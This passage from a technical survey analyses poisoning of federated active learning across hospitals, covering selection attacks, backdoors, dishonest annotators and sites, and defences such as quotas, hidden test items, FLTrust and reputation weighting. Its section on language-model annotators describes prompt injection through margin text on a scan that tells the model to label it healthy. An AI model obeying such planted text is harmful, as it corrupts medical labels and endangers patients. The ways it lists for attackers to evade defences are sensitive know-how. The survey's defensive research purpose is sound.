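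In tests with ten very different sites, IFAL had the highest final accuracy on all three photograph datasets. It did less well in Zong and Huang's later comparison on retinal scans, where it scored 68.4% and random selection scored 68.3%.

IFAL's noise filter does not protect against a dishonest annotator, because it runs before anyone labels the example. It might lower the rank of planted scans that confuse all three models, but these would still outrank scans on which the models agree. The clustering should also stop a group of nearly identical scans from taking many queries. An intruder in the hospital would have all three models and could design scans around them. A supplier with only the global model would have to guess how the other two would respond.

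### Choosing with a foundation model

In *FAST*, a federated active learning method built on foundation models, each site passes its images through the unchanged encoder of SigLIP, a large public vision-language model trained by a third party. People label a random 1% of the images, and every other image gets the majority label of its nearest labelled neighbours. People then label the images whose guessed class is least certain. The sites train on all the labels, both guessed and human, with no further queries.

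With 5% of the images labelled by people, this method reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. LoGo reached 71.7% with 40% labelled and needed eight times as many communication rounds. Much of the advantage seems to come from the guesses. In a separate test, raising the budget for further human labels from zero to 80% of the images improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 75.9% to 77.5%. Human labels mattered more on tissue images, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 85.5%.

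Relying on a few early labels creates a risk that the other methods do not have. The sites upload embeddings of their labelled images, and the orchestrator redistributes them for guessing labels. If one hospital uploaded embeddings of a rare tumour labelled "benign", scans of that tumour at the other nine hospitals could be given the same label, and most of those scans would never reach a radiologist.

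In a variant of *FAST*, the sites train only a final layer on top of the unchanged encoder, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 96.0% with a 20% label budget. But Müller and Böttinger attacked this same arrangement at a single site, where an attacker needed to know only the public part of the model to use up the label budget.

### Letting the orchestrator share out the labels

Annotators are expensive to recruit, so an orchestrator may prefer to label many examples at a few sites. *Diffusion-Based Active Learning for Distributed Client Manifolds* (Kim, 2025) proposes a way to pick those sites without seeing their data.

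Each site uses the global model to predict labels for its unlabelled examples, trains on these predictions and uploads the change in parameters. Sites whose changes point in similar directions tend to have similar data. The orchestrator also uses each site's average entropy. It estimates how much labelling one site would reduce uncertainty at the sites most like it, adds this estimate to the site's own entropy after putting both on a common scale, and picks the site with the highest total.

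Kim tested the method on five datasets divided among 100 or 300 sites. It was significantly more accurate than random selection in 93.6% of comparisons and never significantly worse. Picking sites by entropy alone was better than random selection in 28.2% of comparisons and worse in 17.3%, apparently because it can favour an unusual site whose labels don't help the other sites. In a small constructed example, an isolated site had the highest entropy, at 1.1, while the others had random values between 0 and 1, but Kim's method did not pick it.

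This might stop a site that lies carelessly, but a dishonest site supplies both things the orchestrator compares. It could exaggerate its entropy and also upload a change that resembles those of many honest sites, so that it doesn't look isolated. Since the total includes the site's own entropy, a large enough exaggeration might succeed even if the site does look isolated. The orchestrator can reject reports above 3.32 bits, the maximum entropy with ten classes, but it cannot check plausible ones.

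In most of Kim's experiments, five of the 100 sites shared all 1,000 labels in a round. A site that successfully lied to get picked every time would supply 20% of the new labels, compared with 1% if every site had an equal budget. The orchestrator also treats the uncertainty at a chosen site as resolved, which makes it less likely to pick similar sites in the same round. Honest hospitals with the same kind of patients could therefore lose their share of the labels to the dishonest one.

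Mohr and Weinshall avoid the first problem by giving each site a fixed budget. They studied very small budgets with two to four sites and found that coordination helps most when the sites are alike, because dissimilar sites cover different parts of the data even without coordination. The table gives test accuracy at ten labels per class for ProbCover, an acquisition function that selects examples to cover as much of the pool as possible.

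| Dataset | Sites | Coordinated queries | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Alike | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 77.8% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Alike | 54.9% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Very different | 49.7% | 56.5% |

Part of the difference comes from the models, because the independent sites also trained their own encoders and classifiers. With a shared encoder, their accuracy in the first row rose from 72.9% to 79.1%.

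The version that exchanges only summary figures, which a dishonest hospital could falsify, also reached 79.1%. At the same budget on the other two datasets, it did slightly worse than independent selection with a shared encoder, but at one label per class on CIFAR-10 it did much better (48.2% against 38.1%). Hospitals that distrust one another could therefore use these figures for only the first few labels, if at all, and select independently afterwards.

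In *Learn How to Query from Unlabeled Data Streams in Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the orchestrator guides the sites but does not pick examples for them. Unlabelled examples arrive over time, and each site learns by trial and reward which ones to query. The reward is the change in the global model's accuracy on the orchestrator's held-out labelled dataset. Sun and colleagues report better accuracy than the methods they compared it with. They assume that the annotator always gives the true label. All sites receive the same reward, so a dishonest site that lowered accuracy would also teach the honest sites that their own choices were bad.

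*Distributed Active Client Selection With Noisy Clients Using Model Association Scores* (2024) accounts for sites that send erroneous updates, for example because their labels are noisy. Its method selects which sites take part in training but does not address which examples they should label.

### Poisoned examples with guessed labels

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tested the attack closest to poisoning an unlabelled pool in a federation in *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*. In their semi-supervised setup, the orchestrator has a small labelled dataset and the sites have only unlabelled data. The orchestrator trains a first model, and each site uses it to guess labels for its own images. The site then trains on the images whose labels the model guessed with at least 95% confidence.

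To make the model misclassify a particular image, the attacker adds slightly noisy versions of it to the unlabelled data, chosen so that the model confidently predicts the wrong class for them. Training on these predictions spreads the wrong label to similar images, and the attacker adjusts the noise to move the error towards the target image.

All 100 sites in the federation took part in every round. The attacker either controlled 30 sites or put the same total amount of poison into a single site. The table gives attack success rates when all sites had a similar mix of classes.

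| Poisoning rate | Digits, one site | Digits, 30 sites | CIFAR-10, one site | CIFAR-10, 30 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% | 84% | 58% | 75% |
| 1% | 75% | 99% | 70% | 94% |

The attack probably worked better from 30 sites than from one because 30 sites had 30% of the weight in the average instead of 1%. When each site held only two classes, the success rates at 0.1% rose to 96% on digits and 86% on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues also tried flipping the guessed labels and sending corrupted updates. At a rate of 1%, these attacks reduced overall accuracy by 4 to 13 points, and at lower rates they failed.

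It is unclear what the 0.1% refers to. The formal definition makes it a share of each compromised site's data, but each site had 400 CIFAR-10 images, so 0.1% would be 0.4 of an image per site, or 12 images across 30 sites. If it is a share of all the unlabelled data, as the abstract suggests, the attacker used 40 images. Both numbers are small, but the experiment measured success on 100 poisoned images, so it does not show how often the model would misclassify unaltered ones.

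To defend against the attack, the orchestrator compares each site's accumulated updates with those it computes from its own labelled data. It accepts only sites whose updates are similar enough, and gives more weight to local models that do well on its test set. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poison, this defence reduced the attack's success rate to 12% and worked better than the geometric median. But the orchestrator had 10,000 labelled images, as many as the ten hospitals in the earlier example would label in ten rounds. The defence also needed a different similarity threshold for each dataset, and Liu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked and imitated honest updates.

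These success rates do not carry over directly to federated active learning, because a person labels the queried images. With guessed labels, the training program accepts a label when the model is confident, and nobody looks at the image. Uncertainty sampling instead selects the images on which the model is least confident. A radiologist who saw a noisy copy of a malignant scan would probably still label it malignant, and that label would work against the attack.

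The attack is more relevant to systems that mix the two kinds of label. In *FAST*, an image that is not queried still enters training with a guessed label, so an attacker could succeed even with a poison selection rate of zero. The same would apply to *METALS* if the devices label their own traffic.

### What federation changes for an attacker

No experiment has tested the argument that follows. It is an inference from the attacks on single sites and from the way federations work.

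Zhi and colleagues' selection attack requires a copy of the ranking model. If the global model does the ranking, every member of the federation has a copy. A supplier without one could therefore get it from an intruder at one hospital and plant scans at the other nine, where the annotators are honest and the training is not tampered with.

The timing would be difficult, because the scans must be in the pool before the ranking begins. The attacker could prepare them on a slightly older version of the global model. The experiments with IFAL had 100 communication rounds between queries. Zhi and colleagues' attack failed to transfer between separately trained models, but the last few versions of the global model probably differ much less from each other.

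A malicious hospital controls both the pool and the annotators at its own site, so it can poison data after selection and does not need to attract queries there. Poisoning after selection was also the more effective method in Mendez's comparison. Attracting queries is therefore mainly useful to suppliers and to a hospital that wants to poison other hospitals' data.

Suppose a supplier plants 50 altered scans at one of the ten hospitals. They make up 0.5% of that hospital's 10,000 scans and 0.05% of the federation's 100,000. The table applies the first-round selection rates that Zhi and colleagues measured for optimised images on CIFAR-10. For random selection, it uses the expected number of altered scans selected.

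| Acquisition function | Planted scans picked | Share of that hospital's 100 labels | Share of the federation's 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Margin | 16 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Entropy | 45 | 45% | 4.5% |
| Least confidence | 48 | 48% | 4.8% |

With entropy sampling, the planted scans would be about 90 times as common among the newly labeled scans as among all scans. A fully compromised hospital could corrupt all 100 of its labels, or 10% of the federation's. The supplier could affect nearly half as many without access to the hospital's labels or training.

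The calculation assumes that hospital scans behave like CIFAR-10 photographs, that the attacker has the exact model used for ranking, and that the hospital has no rule that spreads its queries across classes or clusters. It also assumes that the annotators label every scan they receive. If the supplier instead planted five scans at each hospital and the selection rate stayed the same, about 45 planted scans would still be selected across the federation. Each hospital would see only four or five in a batch of 100, which would be much harder to notice.

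A backdoor may work less well in the federation than it did at a single site, even if poisoned scans reach a 4.5% share in one round. Zhi and colleagues' learner picked almost all of its poisoned images in the first round, and after ten rounds they made up about 4.5% of its 1,000 new labels. The ten hospitals would have 10,000 labels by then, so the same 45 poisoned images would make up only 0.45%. To reach 4.5%, the supplier would have to plant about 500 scans across the federation. If all the poison were at one hospital, averaging would probably weaken the backdoor further.

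Ranking with separate local models might weaken the attack. If each hospital trained its ranking model from its own random initialization, scans prepared on the global model would probably receive few extra queries. But IFAL's local models begin each communication round as copies of the global model, so they may be uncertain about many of the same scans. Separate models would also have to learn from far fewer labels. Zong and Huang's results suggest that local ranking often doesn't reduce accuracy, except where the sites are alike and some classes are rare, as would be the case for hospitals that screen similar populations for the same rare cancer.

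## Tests of defences at the querying and labelling stages

Before a hospital sends an update, the orchestrator can use the label budgets it sets and the program that every hospital runs to influence which scans go to the annotators and how the hospital checks their answers. Rules set this way can protect an honest hospital from a malicious supplier or a bribed annotator, but a compromised hospital can ignore any rule that it carries out itself.

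### Mixing in random queries

If the hospital picks its queries at random, confusing the model doesn't make a planted scan more likely to be queried. But random queries usually teach the model less. They did much worse than selected queries on Lewis and Gale's headlines, and no worse on the network traffic that Aouedi and colleagues used. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, found a difference between these two extremes. To tell aeroplanes from frogs in small photographs with 89% accuracy, a learner needed on average 1,186 labels with random selection and 572 with their method. Their method also trained on artificial variants of the labelled images, so better queries may explain only part of the reduction.

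A hospital can also mix rules. Before each query, Miller and colleagues made a weighted random choice between uncertainty sampling and the rule based on expected improvement. Their mixtures resisted the attack, but the attacker had chosen the boundary points with the lowest expected improvement, which the second rule was almost certain to reject. Miller and colleagues kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding classes that have no labelled examples yet.

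Replacing half of the entropy-selected queries with random ones may keep out less than half of the poison. At the hospital with 50 planted scans, entropy put about 45 of them among the 100 queries. If the hospital instead picked 50 scans by entropy and 50 at random, the entropy half would contain about 22 planted scans if they were spread evenly through the original 100, but all 45 if they ranked highest. The random half mainly ensures that the hospital gets some useful labels.

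*Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) combines equal numbers of uncertain and confident examples. The paper reports accuracy about 6% higher than core-set selection, which selects for variety, but does not test the mixture against poisoning. The theory behind CALruption suggests that the confident half could reveal errors the model has become sure of. That half could also help a dishonest labelling firm, because Mendez's backdoor worked better on confident images in most of the comparisons.

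### Changing the acquisition function

Zhi and colleagues suggest picking the acquisition function at random or combining several, so that an attacker cannot prepare images for one fixed function. They did not test this, but their selection rates allow an estimate for random choice. The last column below averages the other three, giving the expected share of planted images a learner would pick in the first round if it chose one of the three functions at random. The attacker had optimised all the planted images for entropy and poisoned 0.5% of the pool.

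| Images | Trigger | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin | One rule at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wave | 89% | 96% | 32% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 81% | 89% | 26% | 65% |
| Clothing | Patch | 61% | 68% | 8% | 45% |
| House numbers | Patch | 100% | 99.8% | 25% | 75% |

Alternating between entropy and least confidence would achieve almost nothing, because images that score high on one also score high on the other. Margin accounts for nearly all the improvement, and an adaptive attacker could prepare images that score high on all three. With two classes, switching between the three rules has no effect, because they always pick the same images.

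A wider choice of selection rules should help more. The orchestrator could include random selection and selection for variety, and announce its choice only after each hospital has closed its pool for the round, so that a supplier would have to prepare scans without knowing the rule. Zhi and colleagues expect that attackers could also target selection for variety by using distances between images instead of uncertainty.

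### Limits on sites, clusters and suppliers

With equal labelling budgets, one compromised hospital among ten can supply at most 10% of the new labels. But equal budgets also prevent the orchestrator from assigning extra labelling to the hospitals where it would help most. None of the experiments described so far measured this drawback with an attacker present.

A hospital can also limit how many labels go to similar scans. Lin and colleagues group the unlabelled images into clusters and give each cluster a quota. Within a cluster, the learner picks the images furthest from any labelled image. Suppose a hospital forms 20 clusters and labels five scans from each. The images that Müller and Böttinger designed to use up the label budget all have nearly the same features, so they should fall into one cluster and take five labels instead of all 100.

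A quota protects less well against a backdoor with correct labels, because the attacker can vary the images within the target class. Planted scans can take at most ten labels if the target class is a rare tumour that fills two of the 20 clusters, but up to 75 if the target class is "healthy" and healthy scans fill 15 clusters.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on 67 poisoned images and found that it matched the accuracy of random selection with half the labels. But the attack was meant to change the model's answers for particular images and leave the rest unchanged. As they note, such an attack barely changes accuracy on clean data, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the defence stopped it.

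It would be simpler to limit how many scans from each supplier are labelled. A hospital usually knows where a scan came from. If one contractor provides 5% of the pool, the hospital could use at most five of the 100 labels on that contractor's scans, which would cut the number of planted scans labelled from 45 to five. The limit would also delay the labelling of the contractor's useful scans.

### Screening the selected scans

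Zhi and colleagues recommend anomaly detection, as does *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples*, but neither tested it. Anomaly detection works against active learning because the acquisition function selects unusual scans and an anomaly filter removes them. A strict filter could discard the first examples of a rare disease.

Counting the queried scans in each class may be more useful than judging scans one at a time. Suppose the model distinguishes ten equally common classes, and a supplier has planted scans of one class at all ten hospitals, so that each hospital labels four or five planted scans. Each hospital would then find about 14 scans of that class among its 100 queries instead of 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Across the federation the count would be about 140 instead of 100, which is more than four standard deviations too high. The hospitals could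 add up their counts with secure aggregation. The orchestrator would have to compare the totals with those from earlier rounds, because acquisition functions favour some classes even without an attack.

### Asking several annotators

Suppose three radiologists independently label each scan benign or malignant, and each errs on 10% of scans. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

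That is 2.8%. If one of the three always lies, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the two honest radiologists errs:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

With majority voting, 19% of the labels are false, which is worse than a single honest radiologist would do. But if the same three people had each labelled a third of the scans alone, 40% of the labels would have been false, so voting roughly halves the share of false labels but takes three times as much labelling.

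Annotators' error rate may be higher than 10%, since uncertainty sampling sends them the hard scans. The table shows how often the majority is wrong at a higher error rate.

| Each honest annotator's error rate | Three honest | Two honest, one liar | Four honest, one liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 19% | 5% |
| 30% | 22% | 51% | 35% |

With two honest annotators who err 30% of the time and one liar, the hospital would do slightly better by tossing a coin.

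The hospital could instead keep only the labels on which all three radiologists agree. In the 10% example, the liar then gets a false label accepted on only 1% of scans, but the hospital has to discard the other 99%. With three honest radiologists, it would discard 27%.

These figures assume that annotators make errors independently, but three annotators from the same dishonest firm may all give the same false answer. Repeat labels also do not protect against a compromised hospital, however many honest radiologists it employs, because the hospital collects the answers, counts the votes and trains the model. Its management or an intruder can therefore change the result after the vote. An outside radiologist could check the labels only if the scans left the hospital.

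### Choosing which labels to check

Labelling everything three times is wasteful if most labels are right. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, therefore let the learner choose between labelling a new example and asking another annotator about an old one. For an example that already has labels, the score is

s = (w_M p_M + w̄/K + Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ) / (w_M + w̄ + Σⱼ wⱼ)

p_M is the model's probability for the current consensus label, pⱼ is the probability of that label given annotator j's answer, and K is the number of classes. The weights w_M and wⱼ reflect how reliable the model and each annotator appear to be, and w̄ is the average annotator's weight. For an unlabelled example, the sums over annotators are empty and p_M is the model's probability for its top class. Annotators label the lowest-scoring examples next.

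For example, suppose all weights are equal, there are two classes, and annotators seem to be right 90% of the time.

| Scan | Label so far | Model's prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Malignant | Malignant, 90% | 0.77 |
| B | Malignant | Malignant, 20% | 0.53 |
| C | Malignant | Malignant, 50% | 0.63 |
| D | None | Benign, 60% | 0.55 |

Scan B comes first because the model's prediction contradicts its label. This ordering could expose a careless or dishonest annotator. But if an annotator lied about scan C, the label would go longer without a second opinion, because the model is uncertain about that scan. Uncertainty sampling selects scans like C.

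Goh and Mueller tested the method on robot sensor readings with simulated annotators, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from real people. In both tests, for the same number of labels, it produced more accurate models than random selection, entropy and other common rules. Part of the advantage may come from a better way of combining answers, since the competing methods used a majority vote. In a separate test on the robot data, allowing repeat labels was never worse than labelling only new examples, and Goh and Mueller consider it vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

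The annotators in these tests made mistakes but did not conspire. ActiveLab scores each annotator by how often the others agree with them, so a dishonest majority could score higher than the honest annotators. If two of three annotators always lie and the third errs 10% of the time, each liar agrees with the other two 55% of the time on average, while the honest annotator agrees with them only 10% of the time.

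The method in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, 2025) takes the opposite approach and never asks about the same image twice, on the assumption that an annotator would repeat the error. It builds on selection rules such as ProbCover, which treat a labelled image as representing its neighbours, so a wrong label misrepresents the whole neighbourhood. After each small batch, a filter looks for labels that seem wrong. The learner ignores those labels, which makes their neighbourhoods eligible again, and picks a different image from the same area.

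This generally improved ProbCover in tests on photographs with 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels replaced at random. The gain was small with real human errors, which affected 40% of the labels. Shafir notes that such errors cluster in certain regions because some images are harder to label than others. A variant of the method therefore samples less from regions with suspicious labels.

A dishonest annotator could exploit both versions. If the annotator labels every scan of one tumour benign, the false labels agree with one another and the filter may not detect them. If it does, the replacement scan goes to the same annotator. In the variant, deliberately erratic labels would also steer later queries away from that tumour. This effect is limited because the variant multiplies the weight of the affected neighbourhoods by one minus the estimated overall error rate, so at an error rate of 10% they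 would keep 90% of their weight.

### Hidden test items

A hospital can slip scans with known labels into an annotator's queue. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of labels at random and otherwise makes no mistakes. The probability of getting at least one of 20 hidden items wrong is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

An honest radiologist who errs 10% of the time has the same probability of failing at least one item. One who errs 2% of the time still has a 33% chance of doing so, so a single failure is weak evidence of dishonesty.

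A higher threshold works better if there are enough items. Suppose the dishonest annotator also makes honest errors on 10% of scans, which brings the overall error rate to 18%. The table compares this annotator with an honest one.

| Hidden items | Errors that raise an alarm | Honest annotator flagged | Dishonest annotator flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% | 50% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 4% | 94% |

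Labelling 200 items would use a hospital's entire label budget for two rounds. The hospital could spread them over ten rounds, at 20 per round, but by then the false labels would have influenced many queries.

Honest annotators would fail fewer tests if the test items were easy. But annotators in active learning mostly see hard scans, so a dishonest one might recognise an easy scan as a test and label it correctly. An annotator who lies only about one rare type of tumour is also hard to catch. If 1% of test items show that tumour, a set of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no examples of it.

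Hidden items can come from public collections or a program that generates artificial scans, so the orchestrator can send the same items to all ten hospitals without moving any patient's data. It can also include scans whose true label is unknown, collect repeat labels for them from different sites, and compare the answers.

Shared items can be used to check annotators at honest hospitals, but a compromised hospital could answer every test correctly and then train on false labels for its private scans. A dishonest annotator might also find the public scans online, so newly made or unpublished items would be safer. Artificial scans would have to pass for patients' scans.

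### Testing the model to find a bad annotator

Lin and colleagues also hide labelled images from the attacker, but use them to test the model. The defence retrains the model after each batch of labels. If the model's accuracy on the hidden images falls by more than a set amount, three other people relabel the batch. The learner discards any image they disagree on. If all three agree on a different label from the original, the learner lowers its confidence in the original annotator.

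The choice of three labellers is based on a study in which people labelled CIFAR-10 images correctly 93.9% of the time. If three such people label an image independently and none is malicious, the chance that at least one is right exceeds 99.95%.

In the experiment, 11 annotators labelled aeroplanes and frogs. Ten made random errors on 5% of images, and the eleventh labelled every aeroplane as a frog. With random selection and no defence, accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, even after the learner had used all 3,000 training images. With the defence, it reached 89% using about a third of the images.

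The undefended learner's accuracy, near 50%, is hard to explain. If the annotators shared the images equally, only about 14% of the aeroplanes would have the label "frog", and a classifier trained on the images should do much better than chance. An accuracy that low would make sense if almost every aeroplane had that label, perhaps because the malicious annotator labelled far more than one image in 11. The paper does not report how the images were divided. The parts of the method were also not tested separately, so the 39-point gap is weak evidence that relabelling in particular helps.

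The alarm goes off only when accuracy visibly falls, so it might never detect an annotator who spreads a few false labels over many batches or an attacker who plants a backdoor.

### Honest mistakes and malicious labels

Honest mistakes can far outnumber malicious labels and still do less harm, because they are scattered and partly cancel out. An attacker's errors all push the model the same way. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 training methods on data with false labels divided among 100 simulated sites. One dataset consisted of CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by online workers, with 40% of the labels wrong. When the sites had similar data, plain federated averaging still scored 88% on a measure that combines precision and recall. In the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, deliberately falsifying 4% of all labels stopped the model recognising dogs. The two studies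 used different networks, but the difference in harm is large.

The table gives FNBench scores for the photographs with human labelling errors. FedNoRo and FedELC, which are designed for false labels in federated learning, use the model's average loss on each class to divide the sites into clean and noisy groups, then train the two groups differently.

| Method | Sites alike | Sites differ (α = 0.5) | Few classes per site |
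|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 88% | 73% | 64% |
| Geometric median | 88% | 76% | 63% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86% | 71% | 33% |
| Trimmed mean | 86% | 64% | 48% |
| Krum | 76% | 30% | 15% |
| FedNoRo | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| FedELC | 88% | 82% | 78% |

Krum did worst in every column, probably because it uses only one site's model. FedNoRo and FedELC helped most when the sites differed, but no method was best on every dataset. With 100 classes instead of ten, the plain mean beat FedNoRo and FedELC unless each site had only a few classes.

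Many methods for finding false labels assume that neural networks learn correct labels first, so they treat a high loss early in training as a warning sign. Jiang and colleagues found that this pattern did not hold consistently when some sites had many more false labels than others. A federation with one dishonest labelling firm would be in that situation.

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2023), in *Label noise analysis meets adversarial training*, treat label flipping and backdoors as special kinds of label noise. They add artificial false labels to each site's data during training, so that the local model learns to cope with them, and report that this protects intrusion detection systems. Treating attacks as noise is reasonable when the goal is to limit damage, because the model learns from the label whatever the annotator's motive. The motive matters when the orchestrator has to predict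 what the annotator will do next, because a careless annotator won't adapt to a new defence but a malicious one might.

*Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, 2026) presents Fed-RoSeC, a system meant to handle both honest labelling mistakes and deliberate poisoning. Its 100 simulated sites label Android apps as harmless or malicious. Some sites mislabel apps by accident, while an attacker controls others and flips all their labels.

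Fed-RoSeC first groups the sites by comparing their updates. It selects the group to treat as honest from the overall pattern of distances between updates, because honest sites tend to differ from one another more than attackers with the same aim. The honest group then trains a cleaner model. Each suspicious site uses that model to find examples with a high loss and replaces the most doubtful labels with the model's predictions. Sites whose data now look clean rejoin the training. At the end, the remaining suspicious sites replace all their labels with the model's predictions.

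In three representative tests, Fed-RoSeC reduced the share of false labels from 20%, 55% and 76% to below 10%. FedCorr, an earlier method for correcting honest mistakes, did about as well when few labels were false. When 55% were false, it made the labels worse because the model it relied on had learned from mostly false labels.

However, the corrections take place at the suspicious sites, including the malicious ones. A real attacker would refuse to correct the labels or falsely report having done so, and could then return for the final round of training, in which Fed-RoSeC uses the plain mean over all sites. The paper also assumes that attackers cannot edit their updates. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) likewise corrects labels at the sites with many false ones, which works only if those sites cooperate.

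Fed-RoSeC separates sites mainly by how many of their labels are false. Sites with honest errors on 10–20% of their labels tended to be grouped with the clean ones, so a malicious site that flipped 10% would probably be grouped with them too. The method would also need changes for a small consortium. It forms about √N groups from N sites, then divides the groups into three categories according to their scores. Ten hospitals would form only three groups, too few to show which hospitals belong together.

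### Language models as annotators

A federation could save money by using a multimodal language model to label the scans. None of the experiments above tested such a model, so the risks described here are inferred from how these models work and from the results for other annotators.

The main problem is that the errors are not independent. If a model consistently mislabels 10% of scans, taking the majority of three answers still gives the wrong label on about 10% of them, rather than the 2.8% expected from independent errors. Shafir expects errors by AI annotators to cluster in particular kinds of image, as human errors do. If all ten hospitals use the same model, they will make the same mistakes about the same kind of tumour, and their updates will agree, so comparing hospitals will not reveal the problem. Using different models would help only if they fail on different scans, which the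 hospitals could check with shared public items.

When a language model labels the scans, a malicious supplier with access to the same model can also test many altered scans in private and plant only those the model mislabels. Doing this with a hospital's own radiologist would be slow and would probably arouse suspicion.

A scan may also contain text, such as an instruction in the margin to label it healthy. A radiologist would ignore the instruction, but a language model may follow it, a weakness known as prompt injection. Such instructions would give an outside supplier control over labels, so someone planting a backdoor would no longer be limited to images from the target class.

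Hospitals could remove text and file descriptions before the model receives a scan, although some of that information may be useful for diagnosis. They could also have a radiologist label a random sample of the same scans. If five scans in a batch of 100 carried such instructions and the model followed all of them, a radiologist who checked 20 scans would have about a 68% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

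## Tests of defences when model updates are combined and the model is retrained

A compromised hospital can ignore labelling rules, but it can change the shared model only by sending an update. The median, trimmed mean and Krum compare updates with one another, so they work only if most hospitals are honest and reasonably similar. An orchestrator that also has other information, such as trusted data or a hospital's past behaviour, may do better.

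None of the experiments below used active learning. Every site had a fixed set of labelled data, so applying the results to federated active learning assumes that the defences would still classify updates from honest sites as honest when an acquisition function picks the training examples.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the orchestrator a reference set of about 100 examples that it has collected and labelled itself. In every round, the orchestrator trains the current global model on this set, as a site would on its own data, and obtains an update g₀. It then gives each site i, which sent the update gᵢ, a trust score:

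TSᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The orchestrator rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

Suppose the model has two parameters and g₀ is (1, 0).

| Hospital | Update sent | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
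|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C | (−100, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The combined update is (0.71, 0.69). Hospital C has no influence on it, and hospital B gains nothing from the size of its update.

The most relevant of the paper's six datasets consists of microscope images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients. Cao and colleagues divided 4,000 images among 40 sites, so each site had about 100, the same number that each hospital in the earlier example labels per round. The sites differed moderately, and eight of them were malicious. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

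| Attack | Mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 76 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| Label flipping | 88 | 61 | 85 | 87 | 88 |
| Updates designed against trimmed mean and median | 36 | 79 | 45 | 56 | 87 |
| Updates designed against FLTrust | 86 | 71 | 50 | 53 | 87 |

The plain mean did as well as FLTrust against label flipping, which fits the theory of Peng and colleagues. FLTrust's reference set helped against edited updates and backdoors. In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10, 20 of 100 sites trained on images with a trigger and false labels, then multiplied their updates by 100. The attack success rate was 100% with the mean, 96% with the median and 2% with FLTrust.

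The reference set can't replace the sites' data. On handwritten digits, a model trained on only the 100 reference images misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data more directly. The orchestrator runs every local model on the trusted data, sorts the sites into two groups by their models' loss, and averages only the models in the group with the lower loss. In the experiment, ten sites had similar data, and five of them attacked from round 15 of 50. The table shows average accuracy after those five began flipping all their labels. Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum that averages several updates, here five.

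| Dataset | Mean | Median | Multi-Krum | Grouping by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32% | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| Clothing | 38% | 36% | 43% | 89% |
| Digits | 37% | 41% | 50% | 98% |

When half the sites are malicious, the updates alone may not be enough to identify the honest half. Trusted data can make that possible, but the orchestrator apparently had about 5,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10, fifty times as many as FLTrust needs.

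The method also forms two groups whether or not anyone is malicious, so it would exclude at least one hospital from a federation of ten honest ones. This barely reduced accuracy when the sites were alike (67.0% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, against 67.3% for the mean). With real hospitals, it might exclude a hospital with unusual patients round after round.

### Keeping a record of each site

An orchestrator that judges each round separately forgets who caused trouble before. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, let it build up a record. In each round, it averages the local models, measures how similar each one is to the average, and discards any whose similarity is too far from the median. It repeats this until no other site stands out. A site with G good rounds and B bad ones then has the reliability

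p = (a + G) / (2a + G + B)

where a larger a makes the record change more slowly. The site's weight in the next average is p times its number of training examples. Once the record implies a probability above 95% that the site sends good updates less than half the time, the orchestrator blocks it for the rest of training.

With a = 2, a new site's reliability starts at 0.5. Five bad updates in a row reduce it to 0.22 and get the site blocked. A site that first behaved well for 20 rounds would have to send 33 bad updates in a row before the orchestrator blocked it. The orchestrator would still discard each update that it recognised as bad, so a good record mainly helps an attacker whose harmful updates sometimes go undetected. Muñoz-González and colleagues report that the method was more robust than the median and Multi-Krum on four datasets.

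Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, combine a record with trusted data. The orchestrator calculates how much each update would reduce the loss on its trusted data. A site's new weight is

(1 − β) × its old weight + β × its share of the total reduction

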